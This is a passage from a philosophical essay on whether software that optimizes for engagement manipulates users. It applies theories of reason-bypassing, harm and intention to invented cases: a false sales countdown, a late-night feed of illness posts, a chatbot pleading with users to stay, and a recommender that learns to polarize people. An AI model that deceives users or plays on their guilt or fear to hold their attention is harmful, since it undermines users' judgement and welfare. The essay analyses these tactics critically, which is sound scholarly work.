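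These accounts overlap with trickery accounts, since people with false beliefs or misplaced emotions usually respond less well to their reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle thinks that the Mistake Account could be put in terms of tracking reasons. But reason-tracking accounts may also apply where it is hard to point to a faulty belief or emotion. For example, a chatbot that held its offers until users were most tired could lead them to choose badly without telling them anything untrue.

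*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a case that is harder to classify. Anna wants to persuade Bob of her pro-choice view of abortion, and everything she tells him is true and relevant. She leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob, because he would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant. Yet if Anna is right about abortion and right that the facts would mislead him, her silence has helped Bob respond to the reasons there are and reach the correct conclusion, even though it kept him from considering evidence he would have wanted to weigh.

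Breakey calls such omissions rationally manipulative only when the listener has no compelling reason to expect them. People expect salespeople to present only one side, so a sales page that omits a rival's better product is not rationally manipulative. A chatbot that left out the same information might be, if people consulted it as an impartial adviser.

### Who sets the standard

Trickery accounts need a standard for what counts as a faulty belief, desire or emotion. In 1996, Noggle chose the influencer's own standard. On his account, a manipulator tries to move someone away from the beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator thinks are ideal for that person. Manipulation then resembles lying, since liars assert what they believe to be false. Noggle also argued that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people cannot tell when they are breaking it, and the only standard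 they can be sure of is their own. He also doubted that there is an objective standard for whether a situation calls for, say, anger or mere annoyance.

On this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fears are appropriate. Noggle accepts this and adds that what the racist does may be worse than manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives the more extreme example of Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions without manipulating them, because he is not moving them away from what he considers ideal. But if a moment of weakness makes him honest or kind at his own expense, he is moving people away from that ideal, so his honesty or kindness counts as manipulation.

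An optimizer does not even have a self-serving view of what people should think. The software kept the countdown after comparing 4,200 subscribers with 3,000, and nothing in that comparison represents what visitors should believe. By the influencer's standard, nothing the software selects could be manipulative. We cannot always use the company's view instead, because perhaps nobody at the company has looked at the page. For the test to apply to the software, the standard has to come from the facts, such as whether the offer ends or how likely the user is to have the illness he has been reading about.

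In 2018 Noggle suggested keeping the influencer's standard for deciding whether a person is guilty of manipulation, but using objective criteria for questions of public policy, such as whether healthcare professionals should use nudges. Werner objects that this could give the word two uses with no systematic link between them. The objection has less force for optimizers, because software has no guilty state of mind to assess. Hanna, who defends the objective standard, also denies that people who manipulate others are necessarily to blame for it.

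The objective standard also has difficulties. Werner points out that, under this standard, one person could manipulate another by changing her attitudes in a way they both sincerely consider ideal, even after careful reflection. Noggle's doubt about emotions remains too, since no formula determines how much worry a headache deserves. But we do not need a formula to see that a healthy user's fear is out of proportion if a feed has convinced him that he is dying.

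The reason-tracking definitions also mention intentional or deliberate influence, a condition we have to drop, as we did for the awareness test, before we can apply them to software. Christiano's definition of "objective wrongful manipulation" needs less adjustment. In this kind of manipulation, a person or group starts a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning, and either intends or at least welcomes the damage to their appreciation of reasons. The process can affect many people and succeed with only a few. The countdown fits this part of the description, since it produced only 1,200 extra subscribers from 100,000 visitors. Christiano excludes people who had every means of avoiding the manipulation and were simply reckless.

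### Which reasons count

Even if the facts set the standard, we need to decide which reasons people should respond to. Subjective reasons depend on what a person already believes and wants. A visitor who believes the false countdown and subscribes before it ends has responded well to her subjective reasons. If only those reasons counted, the countdown would not count as manipulation.

Objective reasons depend on how things actually are. The false deadline gave the visitor no objective reason to hurry, but she may have had a good one to subscribe if the service suited her and the price was fair. On Renzo's account, the countdown could still have manipulated her by getting her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Some of the 2,730 subscribers without regrets may have been manipulated in this way.

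Christiano suggests a third approach: asking what a person would have concluded with plenty of time and without the flaw in her reasoning. This approach relies on the actual facts and the person's own aims, which seems right for decisions about subscriptions or exercise, where people want different things. By this standard, the countdown's effect would be objectionable on anyone who would not have subscribed had she known the offer was not ending.

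The test is less helpful when a person's own standards are part of the problem. Werner mentions irrationally guilt-ridden or submissive people, whom a manipulator can exploit without changing their standards. If a user sincerely believes that it is always wrong to leave someone who asks him to stay, more time to think may not help him log off. We would then need to criticize the belief itself, and the test would depend on a more controversial view about what people have reason to do.

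### The five cases

The table applies three versions of the reason test to the five invented cases, with the facts as the standard.

| | Any non-rational influence | Faulty state or weak-willed choice | Worse response to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Night-time illness posts | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| 2. False countdown | Only if it works by creating a sense of hurry | Manipulative | Manipulative |
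| 3. Unnoticed exercise default | Manipulative | Depends on the alternative | Depends on the alternative |
| 4. Chatbot's plea | Manipulative | Manipulative if users stay against their own judgement | Manipulative if users stay against their own judgement |
| 5. Reminder with a stated purpose | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

The countdown shows a weakness in defining manipulation as non-rational influence. Some visitors may panic when they see the timer, but others may calmly decide that, if they are going to subscribe, they should do it before the offer ends. Because these calmer visitors reason correctly from a false premise, the definition gives us no reason to object to the lie they were told.

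The prescription reminder directs attention to a true and relevant fact, so it improves the user's thinking under any of the three versions. This holds even if the company tested twenty wordings to find the most effective one, unless the chosen wording exaggerated the danger of running out.

The reason test has its clearest advantage over the awareness test in the case of the chatbot's plea, which the awareness test misses because nothing about the plea is hidden. If users think they ought to go to bed and the plea keeps them talking, they are making the weak-willed choice that Noggle associates with manipulative pressure. The plea may also make users feel guilty. If the program does not suffer when they leave, the guilt is misplaced, and users may feel it even if they know this. Other users may decide on reflection that the conversation is worth another half hour, in which case the same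 plea has not misdirected their reasoning.

Christiano makes a similar point about pension schemes that enrol people by default. Employees who stay because they like the scheme have made a choice, and in Christiano's view only those who stay through inertia are manipulated. He thinks this is usually not wrongful, because the outcome matches what they would choose with plenty of time and clear thinking. The exercise default is similar, since users are later glad of it. By his reasoning, the app would manipulate some of its users but usually not wrong them.

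The trickery and reason-tracking accounts give a less definite answer. Users have no false belief about the default, and exercising three times a week is not a weak-willed choice. At most, they fail to think about something relevant, namely how often they want to exercise. Noggle says that acting manipulatively means trying to move people further from the ideal than they already are, so we need to compare the default with what would have happened without it. If the app would otherwise have asked new users how many sessions they wanted, the default has led them to think less about the question. If it would otherwise have started them on two sessions without asking, they would not have thought about the number in either case, so the default has not made their reasoning worse.

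## Harm to the target's interests

Users of the exercise app are glad of the default, and many people would say that nothing else matters. The harm test depends on whether an influence leaves people better or worse off, not on how it works. Harm can have three roles in an account of manipulation. It may be part of what manipulation is, what makes manipulation wrong, or only the threshold at which somebody should step in. An objection to one of these claims need not apply to the other two.

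### Harm as part of the definition

Anne Barnhill includes self-interest in her definition of manipulation. Her 2014 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, builds on Noggle's idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideal settings. A manipulator directly influences what someone believes, wants or feels so that the person "falls short of ideals" for these states. The person must fall short in ways that usually work against her own interests (Barnhill's word is "typically"), or that will probably do so in the present context.

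In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an earlier draft, Barnhill worked towards this condition through examples, several about a fictional George W. Bush. In one, an adviser tells Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush approves torture and the invasion of Iraq because he wants to win. Bush falls short of an ideal because his self-interest is excessive, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice.

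Barnhill argues that manipulation does not have to make people act against their interests. In another of her examples, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. The nurse manipulates him, although the medicine does him good. The word "typically" in Barnhill's definition covers this case, because people who let flirtation settle medical questions will usually do badly, even if this patient did well. The words about the present context cover the case of a treacherous adviser who stirs up Bush's competitive streak, which normally serves him well, knowing that it will put voters off during a debate.

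Barnhill's definition depends on whether a way of responding tends to serve people's interests, so it does not require actual harm. This suits optimizers, because we can observe the tendency across the thousands of visitors who see the same page. The countdown adds almost as many regrets as subscribers, so hurrying because of the timer is very likely to be against a visitor's interests. But going along with a default often serves people well, so the exercise app may not manipulate anyone even if its users think less than they otherwise would. The published wording also omits the draft's word "intentionally" and its reference to the manipulator's own ideals, either of which would have made the definition hard to apply to software.

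### Harm as the reason manipulation is wrong

People often manipulate others to gain something at their expense, so harm is an obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong. But the encyclopedia reports few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target.

Sunstein comes fairly close to a harm-based view. The abstract of an earlier paper of his, reproduced in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, connects the main objection to John Stuart Mill's harm principle on the grounds that people know what is in their best interests, so a choice produced by a manipulator may serve the manipulator instead. On this view, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that usually protects people's welfare. But in *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) also gives the Kantian reason that manipulation insults people's dignity and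 deprives them of agency. He needs a reason like this to object to a manipulator who knows the target's interests better than the target does.

The usual argument against the pure harm view is about manipulation that benefits its target.

1. If manipulation is wrong only because it harms the target, there is nothing wrong with manipulation that leaves the target better off.
2. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away, and she is better off as a result.
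3. Irving may have acted rightly on balance, but it would have been better to help Tonya without manipulating her. So there was something wrong with the manipulation.
4. Therefore, harm to the target is not the only thing that makes manipulation wrong.

A defender of the pure view has to reject the third step. One way to do this is to argue that our unease about Irving comes from experience with people who manipulate their friends "for their own good" and often misjudge what is good for them. That unease may persist even though we are told that Irving judged correctly. This is a reasonable suspicion about any argument from an invented case, but it does not explain why Tonya might resent what he did even after agreeing that it helped her.

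The argument is weaker if we replace Irving with the exercise app. It is unclear whether the default manipulates anyone, and many users would find a question about weekly sessions more annoying than the default. Organ donation defaults, another common example, are even weaker support. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that defaults which increase donation might be beneficial manipulation. But the benefit goes mainly to the people who receive the organs, so we learn little from this example about manipulation that serves its target.

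### Process harm and outcome harm

Some writers on AI would say that Irving did harm Tonya, by interfering with how she made up her mind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes process harms, which arise from the manipulative elements of an influence, from outcome harms, which arise from what the influence leads people to believe or do. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), manipulation always creates process harm, because it tries to subvert the target's deliberation, but does not always create outcome harm. On this view, Irving's manipulation caused process harm even though its outcome was good.

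This reply saves the harm view but takes away much of what made it distinct. To find out whether Irving caused process harm, we have to ask whether he bypassed or misdirected Tonya's reasoning, which is the reason test. If every such interference counts as harm by definition, "manipulation is wrong because it harms people" is no longer an alternative to "manipulation is wrong because it interferes with their reasoning". The distinction is still useful for recording process harm and outcome harm separately, but the harm test differs from the reason test only when it is applied to outcome harm.

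One could answer that people have an interest in making their own decisions, just as they have interests in health and money. Damage to that interest would then be an ordinary harm, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. But we would still need the reason test to detect the damage, and it is hard to compare the value of an hour of undisturbed deliberation with that of an hour of sleep.

Renzo explains what is wrong with beneficial manipulation without mentioning harm. A manipulator who helps you reach your own goal still does not treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Renzo holds that Irving imposes an end on Tonya, even though that end is her success.

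### Gibert's view that the wrong lies elsewhere

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that neither harm nor damage to reasoning makes manipulation wrong. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong when it infringes some other right of the target's, specifically a right against interference. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply by Parmer (2024), describes several of her examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts to take foolish risks. Both influences make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither is even slightly wrong.

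Parmer doubts that these examples are as innocent as Gibert supposes, since people argue about manipulative tactics in sales and sport. Where the tactics are acceptable, competitive conventions may explain why. Parmer also challenges Gibert's treatment of a case in which Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only dated tall men, so that he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert offers no general theory of such rights, and that adding a right whenever a case calls for one is ad hoc.

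Gibert's view works well for the countdown, because a right not to be misled can explain, without any theory of manipulation, why the countdown is wrong. It is harder to say which right the chatbot violates by pleading, since people have no general right not to be asked to stay. For Irving and Tonya, one candidate comes from Jonathan Parry's recent work on paternalism. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) describes Parry's view that people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control how others use their bodies or property. If there is such a right, Irving may have infringed it by benefiting Tonya in a way she had not authorized.

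### Harm as a threshold

These objections do not apply to the claim that regulators and developers should intervene only when manipulation does harm. Someone can believe that Irving wronged Tonya and still not want a law against what he did. The EU's AI Act uses harm as a condition for intervention, and requires that the harm be significant.

Harm alone cannot determine which influence to prohibit, however, because honest influence also harms people. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* gives the example of an AI system that uses rational persuasion to get someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Or suppose that a chatbot honestly recommends an investment, explains its reasons and mentions the risks, and the investment fails. The customer may lose far more than anyone lost because of the countdown. A rule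 against all harmful influence would prohibit ordinary advice that turned out badly, so the rule also needs a separate test for manipulation. The exercise default would then be allowed because it does no harm, and the honest investment advice would be allowed because it is not manipulative.

### Choosing a baseline

To apply even this limited version, we need to say what harm is. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a standard philosophical account, on which an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off had it not been performed. They turn this into a measure by comparing the person's actual utility, a number for how well things went by her own preferences, with her utility under some default action:

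harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

benefit = expected value of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default)

The "max" prevents gains in some possible outcomes from cancelling losses in others when harm is calculated. The expected change in utility is the benefit minus the harm.

Two treatments can have the same survival rate but do different amounts of harm. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either drug. But the second drug kills 20 people, 10 of whom would have lived without treatment, while the first kills nobody. Richens and colleagues' measure gives an expected harm of 0.1 for the second drug and zero for the first.

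Whether a system harms someone depends on the default, or baseline, used for comparison. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor. No such convention exists for feeds. Suppose the user in the night-time case now sleeps six hours a night, and we somehow know how long he would sleep in other circumstances.

| Baseline | Sleep per night | Effect of the feed |
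|---|---|---|
| No feed | 7 hours | Loses 60 minutes |
| The same posts in chronological order | 6 hours 30 minutes | Loses 30 minutes |
| A rival's feed | 5 hours 45 minutes | Gains 15 minutes |
| The user himself a year ago | 7 hours 30 minutes | Loses 90 minutes |

The comparison with his earlier self is the easiest to make but the least reliable, because he may have had a baby since then and would have lost half an hour of sleep anyway. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news feed keeps its readers informed. They describe attempts to estimate "natural shifts" instead, meaning how people would have changed without the recommender. Some proposals to penalize models for changing people's preferences use similar estimates.

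A rival's feed is the natural baseline if the user would have switched to it. But if every feed keeps people awake, each company can excuse itself by saying that its users would have slept no better elsewhere. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default utility to its model, which we could use to compare the user's night with a fixed standard, such as adequate sleep, regardless of how he would have slept with the rival's feed.

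The choice between the other two baselines depends on what we are judging. Someone deciding whether to delete the app should compare it with no feed. That comparison also counts sleep he would lose to any interesting app, so it is less suited to judging how this one ranks posts. A chronological feed comes closer, but it differs from the present feed in many ways besides the illness posts. If the complaint is that the feed shows him more of these posts because of how long he spends viewing them late at night, the best baseline is the same feed without that signal. The company can run this comparison as an ordinary A/B test.

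### What counts as an interest

The table uses sleep because we can measure it, but the user might care more about the posts. On one view, people's interests are whatever they want at the time. The user keeps scrolling at one in the morning, so if his behaviour reveals his wishes, the feed benefits him. An engagement optimizer would nearly always pass this test, because it already selects what people keep looking at. If we asked the user instead, he might say he wanted to be asleep, and the feed would then count as harmful.

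A test based on later endorsement gives him time to reconsider. If he is tired and anxious the next day and wishes he had stopped, the feed harmed him under this test. But the feed may also change how he judges it. After a year of posts about illness, he may believe that constant vigilance is keeping him alive and be grateful for the posts. The feed would then count as beneficial because it had changed him so much. Asking users after a few months away from the feed would help, although they would still have some of the fears they learned from it.

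On an objective view of welfare, lost sleep and needless anxiety are bad for him whatever he thinks of them, so the feed harms him both before and after his change of mind. This view avoids the problem of captured judgement, but it requires someone to decide what is good for other people. The encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who call various sales practices manipulative. Skwire thinks they infer manipulation too readily from choices they consider foolish, and that this shows contempt for poorer people's decisions.

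No single view is reliable in every case. For matters of taste, such as whether a subscription was worth having, the customer's later opinion seems a better guide than an expert's. If the influence may have changed that opinion, some objective evidence is needed to check it.

### Gains and losses across many people

Judging the sales page by the number of regrets already assumes that later endorsement is what matters. Compared with the plain page, the countdown produces 30 more subscribers who are content and 1,170 more who regret subscribing. The table gives the results if each regretful subscriber loses $20 and each content subscriber gains either $50 or $1,000 after paying for the subscription.

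| | Worth $50 | Worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total change for all visitors | −$21,900 | +$6,600 |
| Average change per visitor | −22 cents | +7 cents |
| Average value per subscriber | Falls from $43 to $25.50 | Falls from $898 to $643 |
| Largest loss to any one visitor | $20 | $20 |

The total and the average per visitor always lead to the same conclusion about whether the page does more harm than good, since both pages have 100,000 visitors. But the same loss sounds serious as a total of $21,900 and minor as 22 cents per visitor. The average per subscriber can lead to a different conclusion, because the countdown brings in so many people who do not want the service. In the second column, that average falls although visitors as a whole gain.

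If we care most about whoever does worst, neither column looks better, because 30 delighted subscribers don't help someone who has lost $20. On this reading, the number of regretful subscribers also doesn't matter, so one would count as much as 1,170.

Richens and colleagues offer a compromise that gives harms extra weight. Their harm-averse score subtracts λ times the harm from the ordinary utility, where we choose λ. In the second column, the benefits come to $30,000 and the harms to $23,400, so any λ above about 0.28 is enough to reject the countdown. In the first column, the countdown fails even without extra weight.

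These calculations assume that the countdown only adds subscribers. It may also have driven away people who would have been happy with the service, and rushed others into subscribing who turned out to like it. Only 300 people regret subscribing on the plain page, so at least 1,170 of those who regret it on the countdown page are worse off because of the countdown. But the same test results are compatible with as many as 4,170 people being worse off and 3,030 better off so, as with the two drugs, the totals do not determine how many individuals are worse off.

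An optimizer can also do small harms to a great many people. Suppose a feed shortens the sleep of 100 million users by ten minutes a night. Hardly anyone would call ten minutes a significant harm, so if we consider each user separately, there seems to be nothing worth preventing. But together the users lose more than 16 million hours every night, and one company caused the whole loss with one decision. We would not excuse a bank that took a cent from every account just because no customer missed it. One may still doubt that slight tiredness, in any number of people, adds up to a harm as bad as the collapse of one person's health.

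An average loss of ten minutes can also hide large losses to a minority of users. It could mean that everyone loses ten minutes, or that 95 percent of users lose nothing and 5 percent lose three hours and twenty minutes. In the second case, five million people suffer a harm that is significant on any view, and the company would have to look at how the losses are distributed to find them.

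## Manipulation by systems that intend nothing

The people who built a feed that costs five million users their sleep may have wanted nothing of the kind. Most definitions of manipulation mention intention. The awareness and reason tests leave it out so that they can apply to software, but this needs a defence, because three claims that seem plausible separately cannot all be true:

1. Nobody manipulates anyone without intending to.
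2. An engagement optimizer has no intentions.
3. Engagement optimizers sometimes manipulate their users, even when nobody at the company intends it.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, raises the still-open question of how to evaluate cases in which a system misleads people and no identifiable human intention explains it.

### Recklessness and unconscious motives

People can manipulate each other without planning to. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without being aware of any intention to do so, if they aim at some result and are reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she would like. The gifts seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this.

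Both philosophers weaken the requirement of intention but keep it. Joan has a motive, even if she hides it from herself, and reckless people disregard a risk they could have taken seriously. The software that kept the countdown had no hidden motive and could not disregard a risk it had no way to consider.

Christiano thinks the ordinary concept of manipulation is mainly about the manipulator's motives, which makes it a poor fit for his question of whether some citizens have less political power because others can steer them. But even his "objective" manipulation requires someone who at least welcomes the damage to people's reasoning. A manager who is pleased to see visitors falling for a false deadline meets this condition. If the testing is fully automatic and nobody has looked at the page, nobody meets it. Welcoming the extra subscriptions isn't enough, since the company would welcome them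 from an honest page too.

### Blaming the designers

Another response is to deny that the software manipulates anyone and to look for a manipulator among the people behind it. Sometimes there is one. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said in 2017 that its builders had asked how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible and knew they were exploiting a psychological weakness.

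Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post based on a 2022 paper by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, describes a case in which an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows users of every political persuasion videos urging insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, and others are repelled but cannot stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this or try to manipulate anybody, but Pepp and her co-authors find it tempting to say that the algorithm manipulated at least the users who were repelled.

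Carelessness may be a good reason to blame the engineer, but it is a poor criterion for manipulation. Suppose two companies show visitors the same false countdown. One switched on automated testing and never looked at the results. The other employed a reviewer who checked every page and, despite reasonable care, missed the false deadline. The first company is more to blame, but both companies' visitors are in the same position, so how careful each company was should not affect which pages we take down.

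A milder response, associated with Sven Nyholm, is to call such influence "manipulation-like". The label fits the intuition that something is missing when there is no manipulator to resent. It changes little for anyone who wants to prevent the influence, because they would still need criteria for what counts as manipulation-like, and those criteria could not mention intention.

### Why the output is there

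Pepp and her co-authors consider three ways of understanding the claim that algorithms manipulate us. People who say it may be speaking loosely about designers and companies, or they may be using a concept of manipulation that does not require intention. Or we may have to admit that we don't really know what the claim means. Pepp and her co-authors favour a concept without intention, but they see why few others have wanted one.

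Their example is Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. To exclude such accidents, Pepp and her co-authors propose two conditions. A feature or behaviour is manipulative if

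- it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
- this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

The insurrection videos are in people's feeds partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to, whereas Daniel's reaction to the stranger's face plays no part in why he sees it.

The idea resembles the biological notion of function. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Similarly, the night-time illness posts are in the user's feed because he lingers on them. They also make him tired at work, but his tiredness doesn't explain why the posts are there.

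This suits optimizers well, because an optimizer keeps outputs because of their effects, and a company can record the comparison that led to each choice. But the record may not show which part of an output had the effect. Suppose the winning sales page had both a false countdown and a lower price. It might have won because of the price alone. To find out, the company would have to test the page with and without the countdown.

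The "bypass" condition also needs to cover misdirected reasoning, since a visitor may reason carefully from a false deadline. The countdown then counts as manipulative. The prescription reminder does not, even if the app kept its wording because it worked, since it does not misdirect anyone. The exercise default probably does count, because it won in testing by getting people to accept it without thinking. Those who think a welcome default cannot be manipulative will see this as an objection.

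### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk's account also doesn't require intention, but it allows an influence to be manipulative without making anyone's reasoning worse. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he gives two conditions for acting manipulatively. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. In an example Klenk takes from Barnhill, a seller bakes cookies before an open house so that buyers will feel better about the place. There may be excellent reasons to buy the house, but the smell of cookies does not reveal them, and the seller did not choose it for that purpose.

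The view resembles Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator similarly need not want anyone to reason badly. Klenk first called this influence "careless", but people took the word to mean that manipulators are lazy, when many plan in detail, so he now speaks of indifference.

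"Aims" and "disregards" still sound like descriptions of a mind. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces them with functions and explanations. Influence is manipulative when it has the function of producing some effect and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain why that method was used. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any designer meant to trap them. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching, and whether a user has a reason to watch an extremist video does not affect whether the algorithm selects it.

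Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that we can know in advance that some optimizers are manipulative:

1. An engagement optimizer selects whatever will maximize engagement.
2. It therefore reveals reasons to users only when doing so happens to increase engagement.
3. So revealing reasons is not what it aims at, even when it does reveal them.
4. Influence that aims at an effect and not at revealing reasons is manipulative.
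5. Therefore, the optimizer's influence is manipulative.

Klenk's example of a system that reveals reasons is the nutrition app Cronometer, whose emails tell customers that logging an activity in the first week makes people more likely to keep using the app. This gives customers a reason to log something. But if the app sends the message only because no other message works as well, Klenk thinks we should describe its aim as maximizing the response.

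He says that the aim of maximizing a behaviour necessarily "crowds out" the aim of revealing reasons, and he compares the two to intending to leave a room and intending to stay in it. The comparison is too strong, because a company could first reject every page that hides or misstates the terms of its offer and then keep the best-selling page among those that remain. Visitors would then see that page partly because of what it reveals. The argument applies to systems that maximize a score without such a restriction, and how many real systems do this is an empirical question.

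A more serious objection is that the indifference view makes nearly all optimization manipulative. If the plain sales page had sold more subscriptions than the countdown, the software would have kept it for the same reason, and the plain page would have been manipulative too. So would the prescription reminder, if the app chose its wording by testing. A criterion that applies to nearly every output doesn't help anyone decide which ones to prohibit. Klenk admits that his account is broad. He does not think manipulation is always wrong, and he says many everyday cases involve only a slight blemish. But he also lists as an unsolved problem the danger of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

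Christiano raises two further objections to defining manipulation as indifference. The first is that people can manipulate others with regret, when they would have preferred to give reasons but did not expect reasons to work. Klenk's later wording can cover these people, because they still chose their method for its effectiveness. The second concerns a man who gives someone an excellent argument but would have used any trick that worked better. Christiano agrees that the man is a manipulative person but doubts that he has manipulated anyone.

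Klenk himself separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, which partly answers this objection. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago wronged Othello by deceiving him, and Othello's beliefs would have been just as manipulated if Iago had been a robot. On this account, visitors who subscribed because of the false deadline were manipulated, since the page deprived them of a truth they were entitled to. People who renewed a prescription after an accurate reminder were not, even if the system that sent it was indifferent to their reasons. Like Gibert's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates some other right, this account needs a separate theory of what people are entitled to.

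The indifference view is more useful for assessing a selection process than for assessing its outputs. It identifies systems in which nothing prevents a misleading page from being selected. A company that runs such a system has reason to inspect the outputs, even if most of them are harmless.

### Technical definitions of intent

Some computer scientists would reject the claim that optimizers have no intentions, because they define intention in a way that does not require a conscious mind. Henry Ashton bases his definitions on criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarize the basic one, an AI system intends a result if

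- it could have acted otherwise,
- it can observe whether the result occurs,
- it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
- it benefits from the result.

The software that kept the countdown could have kept the plain page instead. It records subscriptions, its test predicted that the countdown would bring more of them, and its score rises when people subscribe, so we can say that it intends the subscriptions. It does not record what visitors believe about the deadline, so it does not intend to mislead them.

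In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have rated some other action at least as highly had the effect been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a feed can show a user either mixed posts or posts about illness tonight. The posts about illness hold his attention for slightly less time, but they worry him, and when he is worried he spends longer on the feed the next day.

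| | Minutes tonight | Minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed posts | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Illness posts | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Mixed posts, if he will be worried anyway | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A feed scored on the total will show the illness posts. If the user were going to be worried anyway, mixed posts would score higher, so the illness posts are worth showing only because they worry him. The feed therefore intends to affect his worry under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. But that definition relies on the agent's own estimates of cause and effect. A feed that predicts only minutes has no estimate of anyone's worry, and its calculations would not include the last row of the table.

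*Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a system as an agent, roughly, if it would have adapted its behaviour had its actions affected the world differently. This test does not depend on what the system represents. The sales software meets it because the software would have dropped the countdown if the countdown had put visitors off.

These definitions make clear what it means for an optimizer to aim at something. However, it usually aims at its score, and would have done so even if it had settled on an honest page. Philosophers who require intention usually mean something more, such as an intention to hide the influence or exploit a weakness. A system could have such an intention only if it represented what users believe or feel. A language model that plans its replies might do so. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for evidence in a model's internal workings, or even in its answers to questions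 about its intentions.

### Incentives

We can often tell what a training set-up rewards without knowing whether the system intends anything. An incentive is a feature of the set-up that gives the system a higher score when a person changes in some way. The standard tool for finding incentives is the causal influence diagram, which has three types of node joined by arrows from cause to effect. Decision nodes represent what the system chooses, utility nodes represent what it is trained to increase, and structure nodes represent the other relevant facts.

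In the diagram for the simplified feed, the decision is which posts to show tonight. The utility nodes are tonight's viewing time and tomorrow's, and the user's worry tomorrow is a structure node. The important arrows form two paths:

- tonight's posts → tonight's viewing time
- tonight's posts → tomorrow's worry → tomorrow's viewing time

Another node represents the user's current interests. It has one arrow to tonight's posts, because the feed uses this information to choose them, and another to tonight's viewing time.

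*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive" as an incentive to control something as a means to a higher score. Such an incentive is possible if a path of arrows in the diagram leads from the decision, through the thing in question, to a utility node. Here such a path runs through the user's worry. Whether the incentive actually exists depends on the numbers, and in this case it does, because if the illness posts did not worry him, they would earn 35 minutes tonight and 40 tomorrow, less than the mixed posts earn.

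The incentive also depends on how long a period the score covers. If the company counted only tonight's viewing time, the path through tomorrow's worry would no longer lead to a utility node, and the feed would choose the mixed posts. Short-term scores can still create other incentives, since an alarming post may hold someone's attention at once. Carroll and colleagues think this probably explains part of the spread of angry content and clickbait. But a system that plans over many steps has more opportunities to influence its users. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarize its users with early recommendations because it could then satisfy their tastes more reliably.

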